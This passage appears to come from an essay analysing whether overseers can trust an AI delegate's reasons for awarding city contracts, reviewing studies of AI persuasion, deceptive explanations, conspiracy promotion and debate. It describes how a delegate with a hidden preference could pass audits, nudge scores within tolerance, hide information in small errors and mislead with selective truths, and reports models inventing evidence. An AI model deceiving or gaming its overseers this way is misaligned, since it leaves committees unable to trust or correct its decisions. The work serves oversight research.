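Suppose, again with invented figures, that an audit passes 98% of statements from an honest delegate, which occasionally makes innocent mistakes, and 60% of statements from a dishonest one. If the committee starts out 90% confident that the delegate is honest, its odds are 9 to 1. One pass multiplies those odds by 0.98 ÷ 0.60, or about 1.63, which raises them to 14.7 to 1, or about 93.6% confidence. Ten independent passes raise the original odds to about 1,200 to 1.

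| What the committee sees | Confidence that the delegate is honest |
|---|---|
| One failed audit | 31% |
| One passed audit | 93.6% |
| Ten passes, each an independent test | 99.9% |
| Ten passes, if 60% of dishonest delegates always pass and the rest never do | 92.5% |
| Ten passes, if half of dishonest delegates never state a falsehood | 94.7% |

This is probably the best case for taking reasons seriously. The audit misses most dishonest statements, but a dishonest delegate would pass ten independent audits only about 0.6% of the time. An honest delegate has an 18% chance of failing at least one of the ten, so the committee should investigate a failure before dismissing the delegate.

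The 99.9% figure assumes that the audits are independent. If the staff always check delivery dates and never check maintenance analyses, a delegate could learn to report dates accurately and lie about maintenance. It would then pass the tenth audit for the same reason it passed the first. The fourth row of the table shows an extreme case where 60% of dishonest delegates have learned what the auditors check. Ten passes then leave the committee slightly less confident than one pass did, because an honest delegate would have been more likely to make a mistake in one of the ten audits. The committee can restore some independence by picking claims at random and changing auditors, provided the delegate can't predict the choice.

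One-sided truths are a bigger problem. A delegate that lists only A's twelve real advantages will pass as often as an honest one, because everything on the list is correct. In the last row, half of the dishonest delegates lie and pass 60% of the time, while the other half give only favorable truths and pass 98% of the time. Repeated audits gradually rule out the liars, but no number of passes can make the committee more than about 95% confident that a delegate is honest.

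Even an able opponent might not stop a debater from conveying information unrelated to the question under debate. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) analyses a mathematical model in which one side makes a long series of estimates and the other can challenge any of them. The judge upholds a challenge only if the estimate is wrong by more than a set margin, so a debater can shift many estimates slightly and still expect to win. In the model, the debater uses these shifts to convey the unrelated information. The amount in each round can be tiny, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

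A delegate could do something similar with scores. Suppose it scores each bid out of ten on ten criteria, and the auditors accept any score within half a point of their own. The delegate could add 0.4 to each of Firm S's scores and subtract 0.4 from each of its closest rival's. S would then gain eight points out of a hundred on that rival, enough to settle most close tenders. Holland and colleagues propose a check for discrepancies that persist from round to round. The city's auditors could likewise check whether the small errors all favor the same firm. If honest errors are as likely to help S as to hurt it, the chance of twenty in a row helping S is about one in a million.

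### Reasons as commitments

The legal scholar Frederick Schauer pointed out in "Giving Reasons" (1995) that a reason is normally more general than the decision it supports. A judge who rules for a tenant because the landlord gave no notice has given a reason that applies to every landlord who gives no notice. Giving that reason commits the judge, though not absolutely, to deciding later cases of the same kind in the same way.

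The delegate's statement about Firm A works the same way. If the delegate says in March that A won because its roads last longer, even though it charges 4% more, the city has in effect announced that it will pay 4% more for longer-lasting roads. If the delegate then rejects a more durable bid in May because it costs 3% more, the losing firm can quote the March statement.

A delegate that really applies the published criteria can easily keep these commitments. One that secretly favours Firm S has to keep picking S without breaking any rule it has already announced, and each award adds to those rules. So fifty statements might expose a hidden preference even if no single one does.

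But lawyers often get around inconvenient precedents by *distinguishing* them, or finding a relevant difference between the old case and the new one. For example, the March road may have carried buses when the May road didn't. If contracts differ in just twenty yes-or-no respects, there are more than a million possible combinations, so the delegate will hardly ever face the same case twice. Schauer himself devotes a chapter of *Thinking Like a Lawyer* to legal realism, whose proponents doubted that rules decide cases as much as judges' opinions suggest. If human judges can reach the result they want and then reconcile it with the precedents, a superhuman delegate should be able to do so easily.

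Each distinction is a further commitment, though. If the delegate says that durability matters more on bus routes, it must apply this to the next bus route, where it may not suit S. A delegate that keeps making exceptions to its own rules will end up with a long and peculiar set of them, which the committee can treat as a warning. The committee can also require the delegate to publish its weightings before any bids arrive. But it can't hold the delegate to a reason like "best overall value", which is compatible with almost any choice, so how much the delegate's reasons commit it to depends on how precise the committee requires them to be.

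### Whether the cause matters if the reasons are sound

The last argument is that overseers can judge the decision at hand by the reasons given for it, even if those reasons are no evidence of what caused it. If the reasons for choosing Firm A are sound, A is an acceptable choice, whatever made the delegate choose it.

Yudkowsky's *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007) explains the idea behind this, which statisticians call *screening off*. Whether it is night affects whether a sprinkler is on, and the sprinkler makes the pavement slippery. Someone who already knows that the sprinkler is on learns nothing more about the pavement by looking at the clock:

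P(slippery | night and sprinkler) = P(slippery | sprinkler)

A bribe may similarly make it less likely that the delegate can give sound reasons for its choice. But once the committee knows the reasons are sound, learning of the bribe shouldn't change its view of whether the award is acceptable.

The committee, however, knows only that the reasons *seem* sound. Suppose it accepts 95% of sound statements and 40% of unsound ones. A delegate that decides on merit gives sound reasons 95% of the time, and one that takes bribes does so 50% of the time. A statement the committee accepts then has about a 98% chance of being sound if the delegate decided on merit, but only about 70% if it took a bribe. The cause of the decision would stop mattering to this award only if the committee never accepted an unsound statement.

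People can sometimes check reasoning that they don't fully understand. Irving and colleagues give an example from category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, in which someone who knows some mathematics but no category theory can still see that one statement follows from three others. But they also worry that advanced arguments will depend on concepts the judge can't grasp, or on ways of reasoning that people haven't yet developed. Most reasons for awarding a contract can't be reduced to a short proof. A councillor who doesn't know whether experience should outweigh price in a particular tender can't judge whether the reasons are sound, and so has to consider where they came from.

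Even a committee that judged every statement perfectly would need to know the cause before trusting the delegate with the next tender.

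## How much better than people AI systems persuade

The delegate that can defend 99% of bad awards is hypothetical, and nobody has measured how many bad decisions a real AI system could defend. But researchers have measured how much AI systems change people's minds in conversation, and whether people who argue for a living are more persuasive.

### Champions against chatbots

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which persuaders held 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated the position again. The researchers didn't tell participants whether the persuader was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about a nonpolitical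 topic, and the researchers measured a persuader's effect as how much more participants' ratings shifted than the control group's.

The AI persuaders were models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, with instructions to persuade by providing information. They competed with five groups of people:

| Human persuaders | Number | Pay and preparation | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
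| Random lay people | 132 | £12 an hour, £10 bonus for the top tenth | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | £24 an hour, 13 tournament conversations as practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 an hour, about 8 paid hours of research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 43 | £30 an hour, about 8 more paid hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |
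| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 an hour, issues known a week ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They also picked the policy positions that everyone argued for. In every group except the random lay people, the best four won prizes of between £250 and £1,000. The debaters and tournament performers also earned a bonus for each conversation, based on how they compared with the AI.

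With the coaching tool, debaters could talk to the AI that had beaten them, see how far each of their conversations had moved the other person, and read what the AI would have written at any point. The AI's lead over them fell from 6.0 points in the first experiment to 4.1 in the second. (The 4.6 in the table pools three experiments.) But the debaters improved by only about one point, which could have been chance. The best individual score was 9.9 points, against an average of 13.9 for the AI.

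In the fourth experiment, participants could give Save the Children any part of a £1 bonus after chatting with a canvasser or Claude Opus 4.6. The eighteen canvassers came from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. Compared with a control chat, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6p and the AI raised it by 21.3p, a gap of 14.7p. Some accounts give a smaller gap because they rely on the paper's first version. Clark, for example, reports 10.8 points in *Import AI 462*.

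### Thirty-seven claims in one chat

The AI wrote 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. In the second experiment, the researchers also tested an AI that had to keep its replies to about 55 words and wait about 92 seconds before sending them. With those limits, its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, give or take about 1.7.

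The limits also cut the number of checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of such claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The number of *accurate* claims predicted the effect less well. After adjusting for the number of claims, Hackenburg and colleagues found no clear difference between AI and human persuaders.

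The researchers couldn't tell why more claims persuade people. Each claim may add a little, or a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that appeals to a particular reader. People may also treat a long list as a sign of a strong case. That would be bad for a committee, because a delegate that reads everything can produce a long list for almost any bidder.

An earlier and larger study had already pointed to the volume of information. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 models try to persuade 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. They wanted to know which changes to a model or its instructions make it more persuasive:

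| Change | Extra persuasion (points) |
|---|---|
| A newer GPT-4o, probably the same size, with different later training | 3.5 |
| Sending whichever of at least 12 draft replies a second model predicts will persuade best (open models) | 2.3 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, instead of only to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Giving the model personal information about the participant | 0.4 |

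The second change added less, about 0.6 points, to models that their developers had already trained heavily. But it raised a small open model from about 6 points to about 9, level with a much larger one, so a city couldn't assume that only the biggest models need watching. A supplier that tuned the delegate by rewarding statements that reviewers accept might make it more persuasive in much the same way, even without meaning to.

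Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The researchers used an AI system to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims, after comparing a sample of its ratings with professional fact-checkers' ratings. It rated 81% as accurate. But settings that raised persuasion tended to lower accuracy. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive settings overall, the models made about 22 claims per conversation and 30% were inaccurate, compared with averages of 5.6 claims and 16% across all settings.

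The errors seem to have been mostly a by-product. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but didn't become more persuasive. On this evidence, a delegate under pressure to sound convincing might fill its statements with errors even if nobody designed it to lie.

The link between factual claims and persuasion is strong on average, but telling a particular model to use more facts can make it less persuasive. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, ran two experiments with 19,145 people on the American minimum wage and on college tuition for illegal immigrants. In the first experiment, a borrowed instruction to use facts and evidence made models from Anthropic, Google and xAI slightly more persuasive, but reduced GPT-4.1's effect from 17 percentage points to 13.

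### What the volume means for a reviewer

Without limits, the AI in the 2026 experiments wrote about 1,900 words in an average conversation, roughly the length of the delegate's four pages. If those pages were equally dense, they would contain about 37 claims. If the committee's staff needed five minutes to check each claim, a single statement would take them about three hours, and 200 awards would take more than 600.

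Participants couldn't have done this in a 14-minute chat, and their instincts were a poor substitute. How strongly they felt that their partner had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. They also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. The participants weren't professional reviewers, but a councillor reading 37 unfamiliar claims about asphalt may not do much better without looking them up.

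Unlike them, the committee can read a written statement as slowly as it likes, so an AI's quick replies matter less, at least until statements arrive faster than the staff can check them. Written text also seems less persuasive than conversation. In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues found that a chat with an AI moved people 41% to 52% more than a 200-word message from the same model.

But a conscientious councillor will want to question the delegate about the written statement, and that starts a conversation. MIT Sloan describes a study in which 72 employees of the consulting firm BCG tried to check a language model's output by challenging the model. It responded with more persuasion and kept pushing its suggestions even when they were wrong. The committee would do better to question the engineer, or the cities that own the roads.

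### Whether a length limit would help

If an AI persuades people mainly by giving them a lot of information, the obvious remedy is to limit the length of its statements. A statement with 12 claims would take one hour to check instead of three, so the staff could check every claim in all 200 awards in 200 hours. The delegate then couldn't hide a false claim among dozens that nobody had time to check.

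A length limit would probably reduce an AI's persuasiveness by less than it reduces the amount the AI writes. In 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI's length and speed together, which cut its text by about 82% and its claims by about two-thirds, but its persuasive effect by only about 30%. An AI limited to the persuasiveness of a coached champion debater would still be a formidable advocate before a committee, and a length limit without a speed limit might reduce persuasion less than the two did together.

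Limiting how much the delegate can report could also make selective reporting easier. If the committee allows the delegate only twelve points, a poor firm's twelve true advantages will look much like a good firm's, and the delegate can use the limit to excuse whatever it left out.

So the committee should probably limit the length of the delegate's argument but not the amount of data. It could allow the delegate one page of reasons and require a full table comparing the bidders on criteria chosen by someone else. The staff could check every claim on the page and a sample of the table's entries.

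### Telling readers what the system is trying to do

A warning might also help. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) repeated much of the 2025 design with a newer model and 1,500 British adults, using 60 issues on which people had been relatively easy to persuade. With no warning, the chatbot moved people by 12.6 points. Telling participants they were talking to an AI made no real difference, perhaps because 98% of them could tell anyway. But when participants read the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would defend and the order to hide its aim, the shift fell to 6.3 points.

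A weaker warning may have less effect. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) describes an online shopping experiment in which shoppers saw a "Sponsored" label on some products and were told that the chatbot would promote some of the items. They still chose a sponsored product 55.5% of the time, compared with 26.8% when a chatbot merely listed those products first.

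The committee already knows that the delegate is an AI defending its own choice, so it may be more like the people who read the instructions, who moved half as far. But it won't know about a hidden preference for Firm S, because no instruction to favour S will appear in anything it reads. The 6.3 points also show only that warned people became harder to move. A committee that discounts every statement by half will be less gullible but no better at telling a sound award from an unsound one. To get better at that, it would have to discount bad arguments more than good ones.

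### Reasons to doubt extreme persuasion

Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, thinks AI systems can persuade people but that the results sound more dramatic than they are. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, compares a shift of about ten points to entering a bar mildly opposed to beer and leaving lukewarm about it, still preferring white wine. He argues that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them once they are listening, and that changing a settled view is harder still.

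The effects also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations was also no longer detectable about four and a half months after the donation experiment.

Linch, who writes for the research organisation Forethought, doubts that the laboratory results carry over to ordinary life. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, Linch (2026) guesses that AI systems are somewhere between the median person and the median professional at persuasion, broadly defined to include building relationships and influencing large audiences. Linch gives more weight to how little AI persuasion seems to have changed the world than to experiments in contrived settings. Linch also thinks the donation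 result is overstated, because giving away part of a £1 bonus may be weak evidence about larger gifts.

Laboratory tests could also understate how well AI systems persuade. Linch describes an experiment in which researchers in Zurich secretly posted GPT-4o's arguments on a Reddit forum where people ask others to challenge their views. The model's accounts did better than about 98% of the forum's users. Their posts included lies that an ethical experiment would have ruled out, such as a claim to be a trauma counsellor.

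These doubts are quite convincing about elections and advertising, but less so about the committee. The committee has to read the delegate's reasons, so the delegate doesn't have to compete for its attention. It will approve the award within days, long before the effect wears off. And a modest average shift can decide a close question. Among people who began by opposing a position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the different groups of people.

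Human experts provide another reason for doubt. Technical advisers often know far more than the politicians they advise, and some exaggerate the threats from their own field or let their politics bias their advice. These advisers have influence, but they haven't taken control of democratic governments. Politicians can ask a second adviser, and they usually weigh many of the considerations themselves.

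The councillors could do the same for a while. But the delegate already makes the decisions, and it might also come to summarise most of what the councillors read. After several years of good awards, they might stop looking closely because the delegate has usually been right, even if its arguments were no better than a competent official's.

### Persuading better and justifying anything

An AI can be more persuasive than any human and still be unable to justify every decision. Suppose one delegate's reasons raise the committee's opinion of every bid, good or bad, by ten points. Another's raise it by fifteen points for good bids and five for bad ones. If half the bids are good, both delegates raise opinions by ten points on average and would look equally persuasive in an experiment. But only the second delegate's reasons help the committee tell good bids from bad ones.

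The 48% figure is also far below 99%. More than half of the people who started out opposed stayed unpersuaded, even though the debaters had chosen positions they expected to be easy to argue for. The two figures aren't directly comparable, though. Those people already held the opposite view, while the committee starts out 90% confident that the delegate decided on merit, so it should be much easier to persuade.

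In one experiment by Chen and colleagues, the chatbots argued against each participant's existing view, so the same models argued for a higher minimum wage with some people and against it with others. The results mostly held for both sides of each issue. Someone who read only one of those conversations could learn little about which side was right from how persuasive it was.

But there are respectable arguments on both sides of a minimum wage debate, just as there are for Firm A and Firm B when both are defensible options. The evidence suggests that a present-day delegate could already write a persuasive case for either firm in that situation. We can infer much less from it about whether the delegate could do the same for the firm whose last three roads cracked within a year.

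## Whether false conclusions are harder to argue for

The case of the firm with the cracked roads needs a different experiment, in which the same AI argues for a falsehood with some people and against it with others. If false conclusions are harder to defend, the AI should do worse with the first group. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues ran four such experiments with 3,996 American adults for their paper *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026).

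Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated from 0 to 100 how confident they were that it was true. Only those whose ratings fell between 25 and 75 continued. They exchanged messages with a model instructed to argue either for or against the theory, and then rated the theory again. In three of the four experiments, the instructions also allowed the model to invent evidence. An automated fact-check classed 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true, so a model that argued for a theory was nearly always arguing for a falsehood.

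| Model | Rise in belief when it argued for the theory (points) | Fall in belief when it argued against (points) | False claims when it argued for the theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1: GPT-4o without safeguards | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% |
| Study 2: standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% |
| Study 3: GPT-4o told to use only accurate claims | 4.55 | 10.98 | 5.9% |
| Study 4: Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 40.7% |
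| Study 4: Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 88.6% |
| Study 4: Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82.1% |

Study 4 also included GPT-5.2, which mostly declined to argue for the theories.

### A tie on average

In Study 1, the falsehood did slightly better than the truth, but the difference could easily be chance. The margin of error is consistent with an average truth advantage of about one point at most. In Study 2, the truth did one point better, which could also be chance. OpenAI's safeguards made little difference in that study, because the standard model argued for the conspiracy theory in 97% of conversations, as often as the version without safeguards.

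The averages don't show that the true side produced more large shifts. In Study 1, 16% of the people who heard the case against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. The false side made up for this with more small shifts. It persuaded many people that the theory might be true, while the true side persuaded a smaller number to largely abandon it. A shift that large is therefore about 2.3 times as likely when the argument is on the true side. The committee can't use this signal, though, because it starts at 90% confidence and can rise by only ten points.

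Participants in Study 1 also rated the misleading arguments stronger than the honest ones, at 4.11 against 3.84 out of 5, and said they had learned more from them. They found the misleading model more collaborative than the honest one and no more biased. Costello and colleagues suggest this may be because participants had picked theories they found partly credible, so the honest model had to contradict them. A delegate defending its award to a committee that already trusts it would have the same advantage as the misleading model.

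Trust in AI rose after both kinds of conversation, but more after the misleading kind. Across the four studies, people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction. An overseer who has been misled once might therefore be easier to mislead again.

A committee has more time to check than these participants, whose conversations in the first three studies typically lasted five or six minutes. Conspiracy theories may also be easier to defend than most false claims, because their supporters have spent decades working out arguments that a model can learn from, and nobody has done that for the firm with the cracked roads.

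### What the listener already knows

A quiz experiment seems at first to show that right answers are much easier to argue for than wrong ones. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people for correct answers to ten questions with two options each. During the quiz, most of them chatted with a persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned a bonus for persuading them. On each question, the persuader had to argue for either the right answer or the wrong one, chosen at random. Quiz takers followed Claude 88.6% of the time when it argued for the right answer and 45.7% of the time when it argued for the wrong one.

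But people who took the quiz alone got 70.2% of the answers right, so they already tended towards the truth without hearing any arguments. The last two columns here use the paper's separate accuracy figures to estimate how much the arguments shifted people's answers. These estimates are rough because they treat each group's average as if it were one person's odds.

| Persuader | Right answers alone | Right answers when it argued for the truth | Right answers when it argued for the falsehood | Truthful arguments multiplied the odds by | Deceptive arguments divided the odds by |
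|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid people | 70.2% | 78.0% | 62.4% | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.2% | 82.4% | 55.1% | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| DeepSeek v3 (different mix of questions) | 75.3% | 83.6% | 57.8% | 1.7 | 2.2 |

Claude roughly doubled the odds of a right answer when it argued for the truth and roughly halved them when it argued for the falsehood, so its arguments were about equally powerful in both directions. The truth won more often because the listeners already knew something. A councillor who started at 50% on a question about asphalt would end up about 67% confident in whichever side Claude argued for.

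The quiz takers did become more wary. Their compliance with Claude's wrong answers fell by about 1.6 points with each question, while their compliance with its right answers showed no clear decline. After someone had stayed at least 80% confident of the right answer while Claude argued against it, they followed Claude 60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% otherwise. So overseers can learn from noticing that an arguer is wrong. But Claude was arguing for a wrong answer about half the time, and the quiz takers knew enough to notice. A delegate that misleads its committee about one contract in fifty, on matters the councillors don't understand, would give them far fewer chances to learn.

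In an older experiment, deceptive explanations persuaded people more than honest ones did (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI*, 2024). The 1,192 participants rated statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw an AI's verdict, and could then change their rating. Some saw only the verdict, and others also saw an explanation written by GPT-3, which was already outdated when the results came out. Deceptive explanations moved ratings of news headlines by 0.3 to 0.4 points more than honest ones did.

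The researchers suspect that the deceptive explanations were more novel or emotional. People's initial beliefs may also matter. If most people already doubt a false headline, an honest explanation confirms their view and so changes it little, while a deceptive one contradicts their view and can change it a lot.

The incorrect verdict alone caused most of the shift in belief. Calling a false headline true raised belief in it by 0.71 points, and adding an explanation raised it by another 0.32. Calling a true headline false lowered belief in it by 1.72 points, and adding an explanation lowered it by another 0.72.

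These results deserve less weight than the number of participants suggests. The main findings rest on 589 people, the number given in the version published a year later, *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025). The other participants rated trivia, and the researchers had the wrong answer for at least one item. They counted "The black box in a plane is black" as true and treated an explanation that it is painted bright orange as deceptive, although flight recorders are orange. The researchers also did not include the comparison between deceptive and honest explanations in the plan they registered in advance.

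### Telling the model to use only accurate claims

The models in the first two conspiracy studies were allowed to lie. In Study 3, which had 818 participants, Costello and colleagues no longer allowed the model to invent evidence and told standard GPT-4o to "always use accurate and truthful arguments". The model still lowered belief by 10.98 points when it argued against a theory, but it raised belief by only 4.55 points when it argued for one. The share of false claims in its arguments for the theories fell from 22.8% to 5.9%.

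Much of the model's power to mislead probably came from false claims, but that can't be the whole explanation. In 14.8% of the conversations in which it was told to promote a theory, the model didn't do so. It often began by presenting accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief in those conversations fell by 14.4 points. In the rest, it raised belief by roughly 7.6 points, about 64% of the standard model's effect. So of the 7.4 points that the instruction removed, about 4.3 came from weaker arguments and about 3 from the model not making the case at all.

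In each study, Costello and colleagues used fact-checks to pick out the quarter of misleading conversations with the most accurate claims. Even these raised belief by 10.7 points in Study 1 and 11.5 in Study 2, almost as much as the average misleading conversation. People in that quarter may have picked theories with more real evidence behind them, or the instruction may have made the model more cautious as well as more accurate. Either way, the model could mislead people with few false claims by choosing its facts carefully.

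The fairest comparison uses only the conversations in which the model was willing to argue for the theory, or would have been if asked. In these conversations, when the model was instructed to be accurate, arguing for the theory was about 3 points less effective than arguing against it. This is a small advantage for the truth, with a margin of error from almost nothing to about 6 points. Study 3 was also exploratory, because the researchers hadn't registered a plan for it.

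The city has little reason not to give its delegate the same instruction. It would help with a delegate that exaggerates to sound convincing. But it gives a delegate that wants Firm S to win no reason to obey, whereas GPT-4o had no stake in whether anyone believed in chemtrails.

A delegate that obeyed the instruction could still list twelve true advantages of a poor firm, much as GPT-4o kept promoting false theories with mostly accurate claims. The instruction also would not help much if Firms A and B were both defensible choices.

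### Models that decline to make the case

Study 4 tested four of the most advanced models available at the time, with their usual safeguards and permission to invent evidence. Three of them usually complied, and their results don't suggest that making more false claims makes a model more persuasive. Of the three, Gemini 3 Pro made the largest share of false claims and moved people least towards the theories, while Claude Opus 4.6 made the smallest share and moved them most. Hackenburg and colleagues likewise found that telling a model to make things up didn't make it more persuasive.

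GPT-5.2 argued for the conspiracy theory in only 21.4% of the conversations in which it was instructed to. It argued against the theory in 62.5% and refused in 15.6%. People who talked to it under these instructions believed their theory 14.0 points less afterward. Only 3.6% of its claims were false.

A model like this could provide evidence even to a listener who can't judge arguments at all. Suppose it always agrees to defend a true claim and agrees to defend a false one 21.4% of the time. Its agreement to defend a claim then has a likelihood ratio of about 4.7, which would raise a committee's confidence in the claim from 90% to about 98%. True claims would have this advantage because the model often refuses to defend false ones, and the advantage wouldn't disappear if the model became better at arguing.

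The committee could test for this reluctance by asking the delegate to defend some plainly bad awards. But refusing to promote a well-known conspiracy theory is much easier than refusing to defend the third-best bid for a school meals contract, and developers have reason to train models to recognise conspiracy theories. A delegate with a hidden preference might also refuse in every obvious test case and still argue for Firm S when a real contract was at stake. The results for the other three models show that developers don't build in this reluctance by default.

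Study 4 also found that the truth had a clear advantage in what people said they would post. Before and after the conversation, participants wrote an imaginary social media post about their theory and said how likely they would be to share it. When the model argued against the theory, the share of people who would post in its favour fell by 23.9 percentage points. When Claude or Grok argued for the theory, that share rose by less than 9 points, and the rise could have been due to chance. People may be more careful about what they say in public because they don't want to be caught spreading something false. The posts were hypothetical, but the city could try requiring councillors to explain each approval publicly in their own words.

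### Correcting a false case afterwards

For ethical reasons, Costello and colleagues corrected the false claims before participants left. People who had heard the case for a theory first read that the AI might have used false information, then talked to a second model that had the full transcript and instructions to rebut each false claim.

The corrections worked well. In Study 1, belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had been before the first conversation. In Study 2, it fell by 15.4 points and again ended below its starting level. In Study 4, people who had heard the honest case also got a correcting conversation, and the honest model's effect remained intact. At least with this method, then, a correction doesn't simply undo whatever people heard before it.

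The correcting model had a lot of help, however. It could read the first model's secret orders, so it knew which side had been dishonest, and it knew enough about conspiracy theories to recognise the false claims. Participants heard the rebuttal immediately and had already read that they had probably been misled. A city could arrange something similar only after discovering that its delegate had misled it, and by then it might have signed the contract. There would also be fewer false claims to rebut if the delegate had misled the committee by selecting true ones.

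### Arguing against its own view

A procurement decision often has no right answer, so the delegate may be defending a choice that it doesn't consider best but that isn't false. To study a similar situation, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own*, put 300 moral dilemmas and questions of opinion to four models. They repeated and reworded the questions and kept the 145 on which every model gave consistent answers. They treated those answers as the models' beliefs, though they admit this is a fairly weak measure of belief.

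Each model then took part in a *consultancy*, where one expert argues to a judge for one answer, with no opponent. The judge was a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, which could ask questions between rounds. The models won more often when they argued for their own view than when they argued against it, both in consultancies and when they debated one another.

If this held for a delegate and its committee, the delegate would argue a little less convincingly for an award it privately thought was wrong. But the result may again depend on what the listener already believed. Each question went through eight consultancies, in which the models argued for different sides, and on average Haiku picked the same answer in 78% of them. Many of the dilemmas are one-sided. One asks whether a judge should accept a bribe to let a defendant go despite clear evidence of guilt. The models say no, and Haiku probably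 thought so too before it heard any argument, so a model defending the bribe would lose even if it argued well.

The models could sometimes choose which side to defend. When Carro and colleagues described the judge as someone with the opposite outlook, such as a vindictive person who favoured vigilante justice, the models often argued for the judge's view instead of their own, which they rarely did without such a description. A delegate that wanted its awards approved might similarly favour bids it expected the councillors to like, so defending a bid wouldn't show that it thought the bid was best.

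### What a good-sounding argument predicts

Carro and colleagues also had GPT-5-chat compare pairs of arguments that a single model had written on the same question, one for its own view and one against. GPT-5-chat wasn't told which was which. It more often judged the argument against the model's own view to be clearer, more relevant and better supported, even though the models' own views won more often.

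Carro and colleagues suggest that lying takes more effort and produces more elaborate stories, but they aren't sure that this applies to AI. An unpopular position may simply need more argument. Someone defending taking a bribe would need all the evidence they could find, while few people would bother to cite evidence against it. A procurement committee might then find that the weakest bid came with the most thorough statement.

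Confident wording isn't a reliable sign of truth either. Liu and colleagues found that Claude used more words like "completely" and "totally" than human persuaders did, and that these words were associated with higher compliance. They only counted words, so something else about Claude's style may explain the higher compliance. But a model can add such words to an argument for a true or a false conclusion.

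The ratings from the conspiracy studies allow a rough estimate of how much an argument's apparent strength should count as evidence for its conclusion. In Study 1, the misleading arguments scored about a third of a standard deviation higher for strength than the honest ones. If the scores followed bell curves, about 57% of misleading arguments and 43% of honest ones would score above the midpoint between the two averages. An argument scoring above that midpoint would then have a likelihood ratio of about 0.77 for being on the true side. A committee that was 90% confident in a conclusion should drop to about 87% after reading such an argument for it.

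That would be a strange rule, and not all the data support it. Costello and colleagues also combined participants' ratings of argument strength, new information, collaborativeness and impartiality, and pooled the conversations from all four studies in which the model had followed its instructions. The honest model scored 0.23 standard deviations higher on this measure. The same calculation gives a ratio of about 1.2 and raises the committee from 90% to about 92%. In their discussion, they nevertheless describe the misleading model as better rated. Since the direction of the difference depends on the studies and the measure used, the safest estimate is a ratio close to 1.

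Whether an argument's logic held was more useful than the overall impression it gave. Danry and colleagues checked whether each explanation would support its verdict if everything in it were true. When a deceptive explanation failed this test, people believed the false headline 0.35 points less, though there was no clear effect for true headlines. However, people who rated themselves as knowledgeable about a false headline believed it slightly more after reading a deceptive explanation.

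Councillors could apply the same test to a procurement statement by asking whether each claim, if true, would favour Firm A. An ISO certificate that every bidder holds, for instance, gives no reason to choose A over B. The test should catch careless arguments. GPT-3 produced many explanations that didn't support its verdicts, but a delegate that argues better than any person would seldom make that mistake.

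## Whether an opponent exposes a dishonest arguer

A councillor who misses the flaw in four well-written pages might still recognise it if somebody pointed it out. Firm B would gladly do that for the resurfacing contract, and a second AI system could do it for every contract. Several research groups have tested whether such an opponent helps a judge who knows less than the arguers.

### Debate and consultancy

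Experimenters run debates in slightly different ways. The version in Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, is typical:

1. The judge reads a question with two possible answers, one right and one wrong, and says how likely each is to be right.
2. The researchers assign each answer to a debater. Both debaters have information that the judge lacks.
3. The debaters write opening statements without seeing each other's.
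4. The judge comments or asks questions, and the debaters reply in turn, usually by attacking each other's case.
5. The judge revises the probabilities, then either decides or pays a small penalty for another round.

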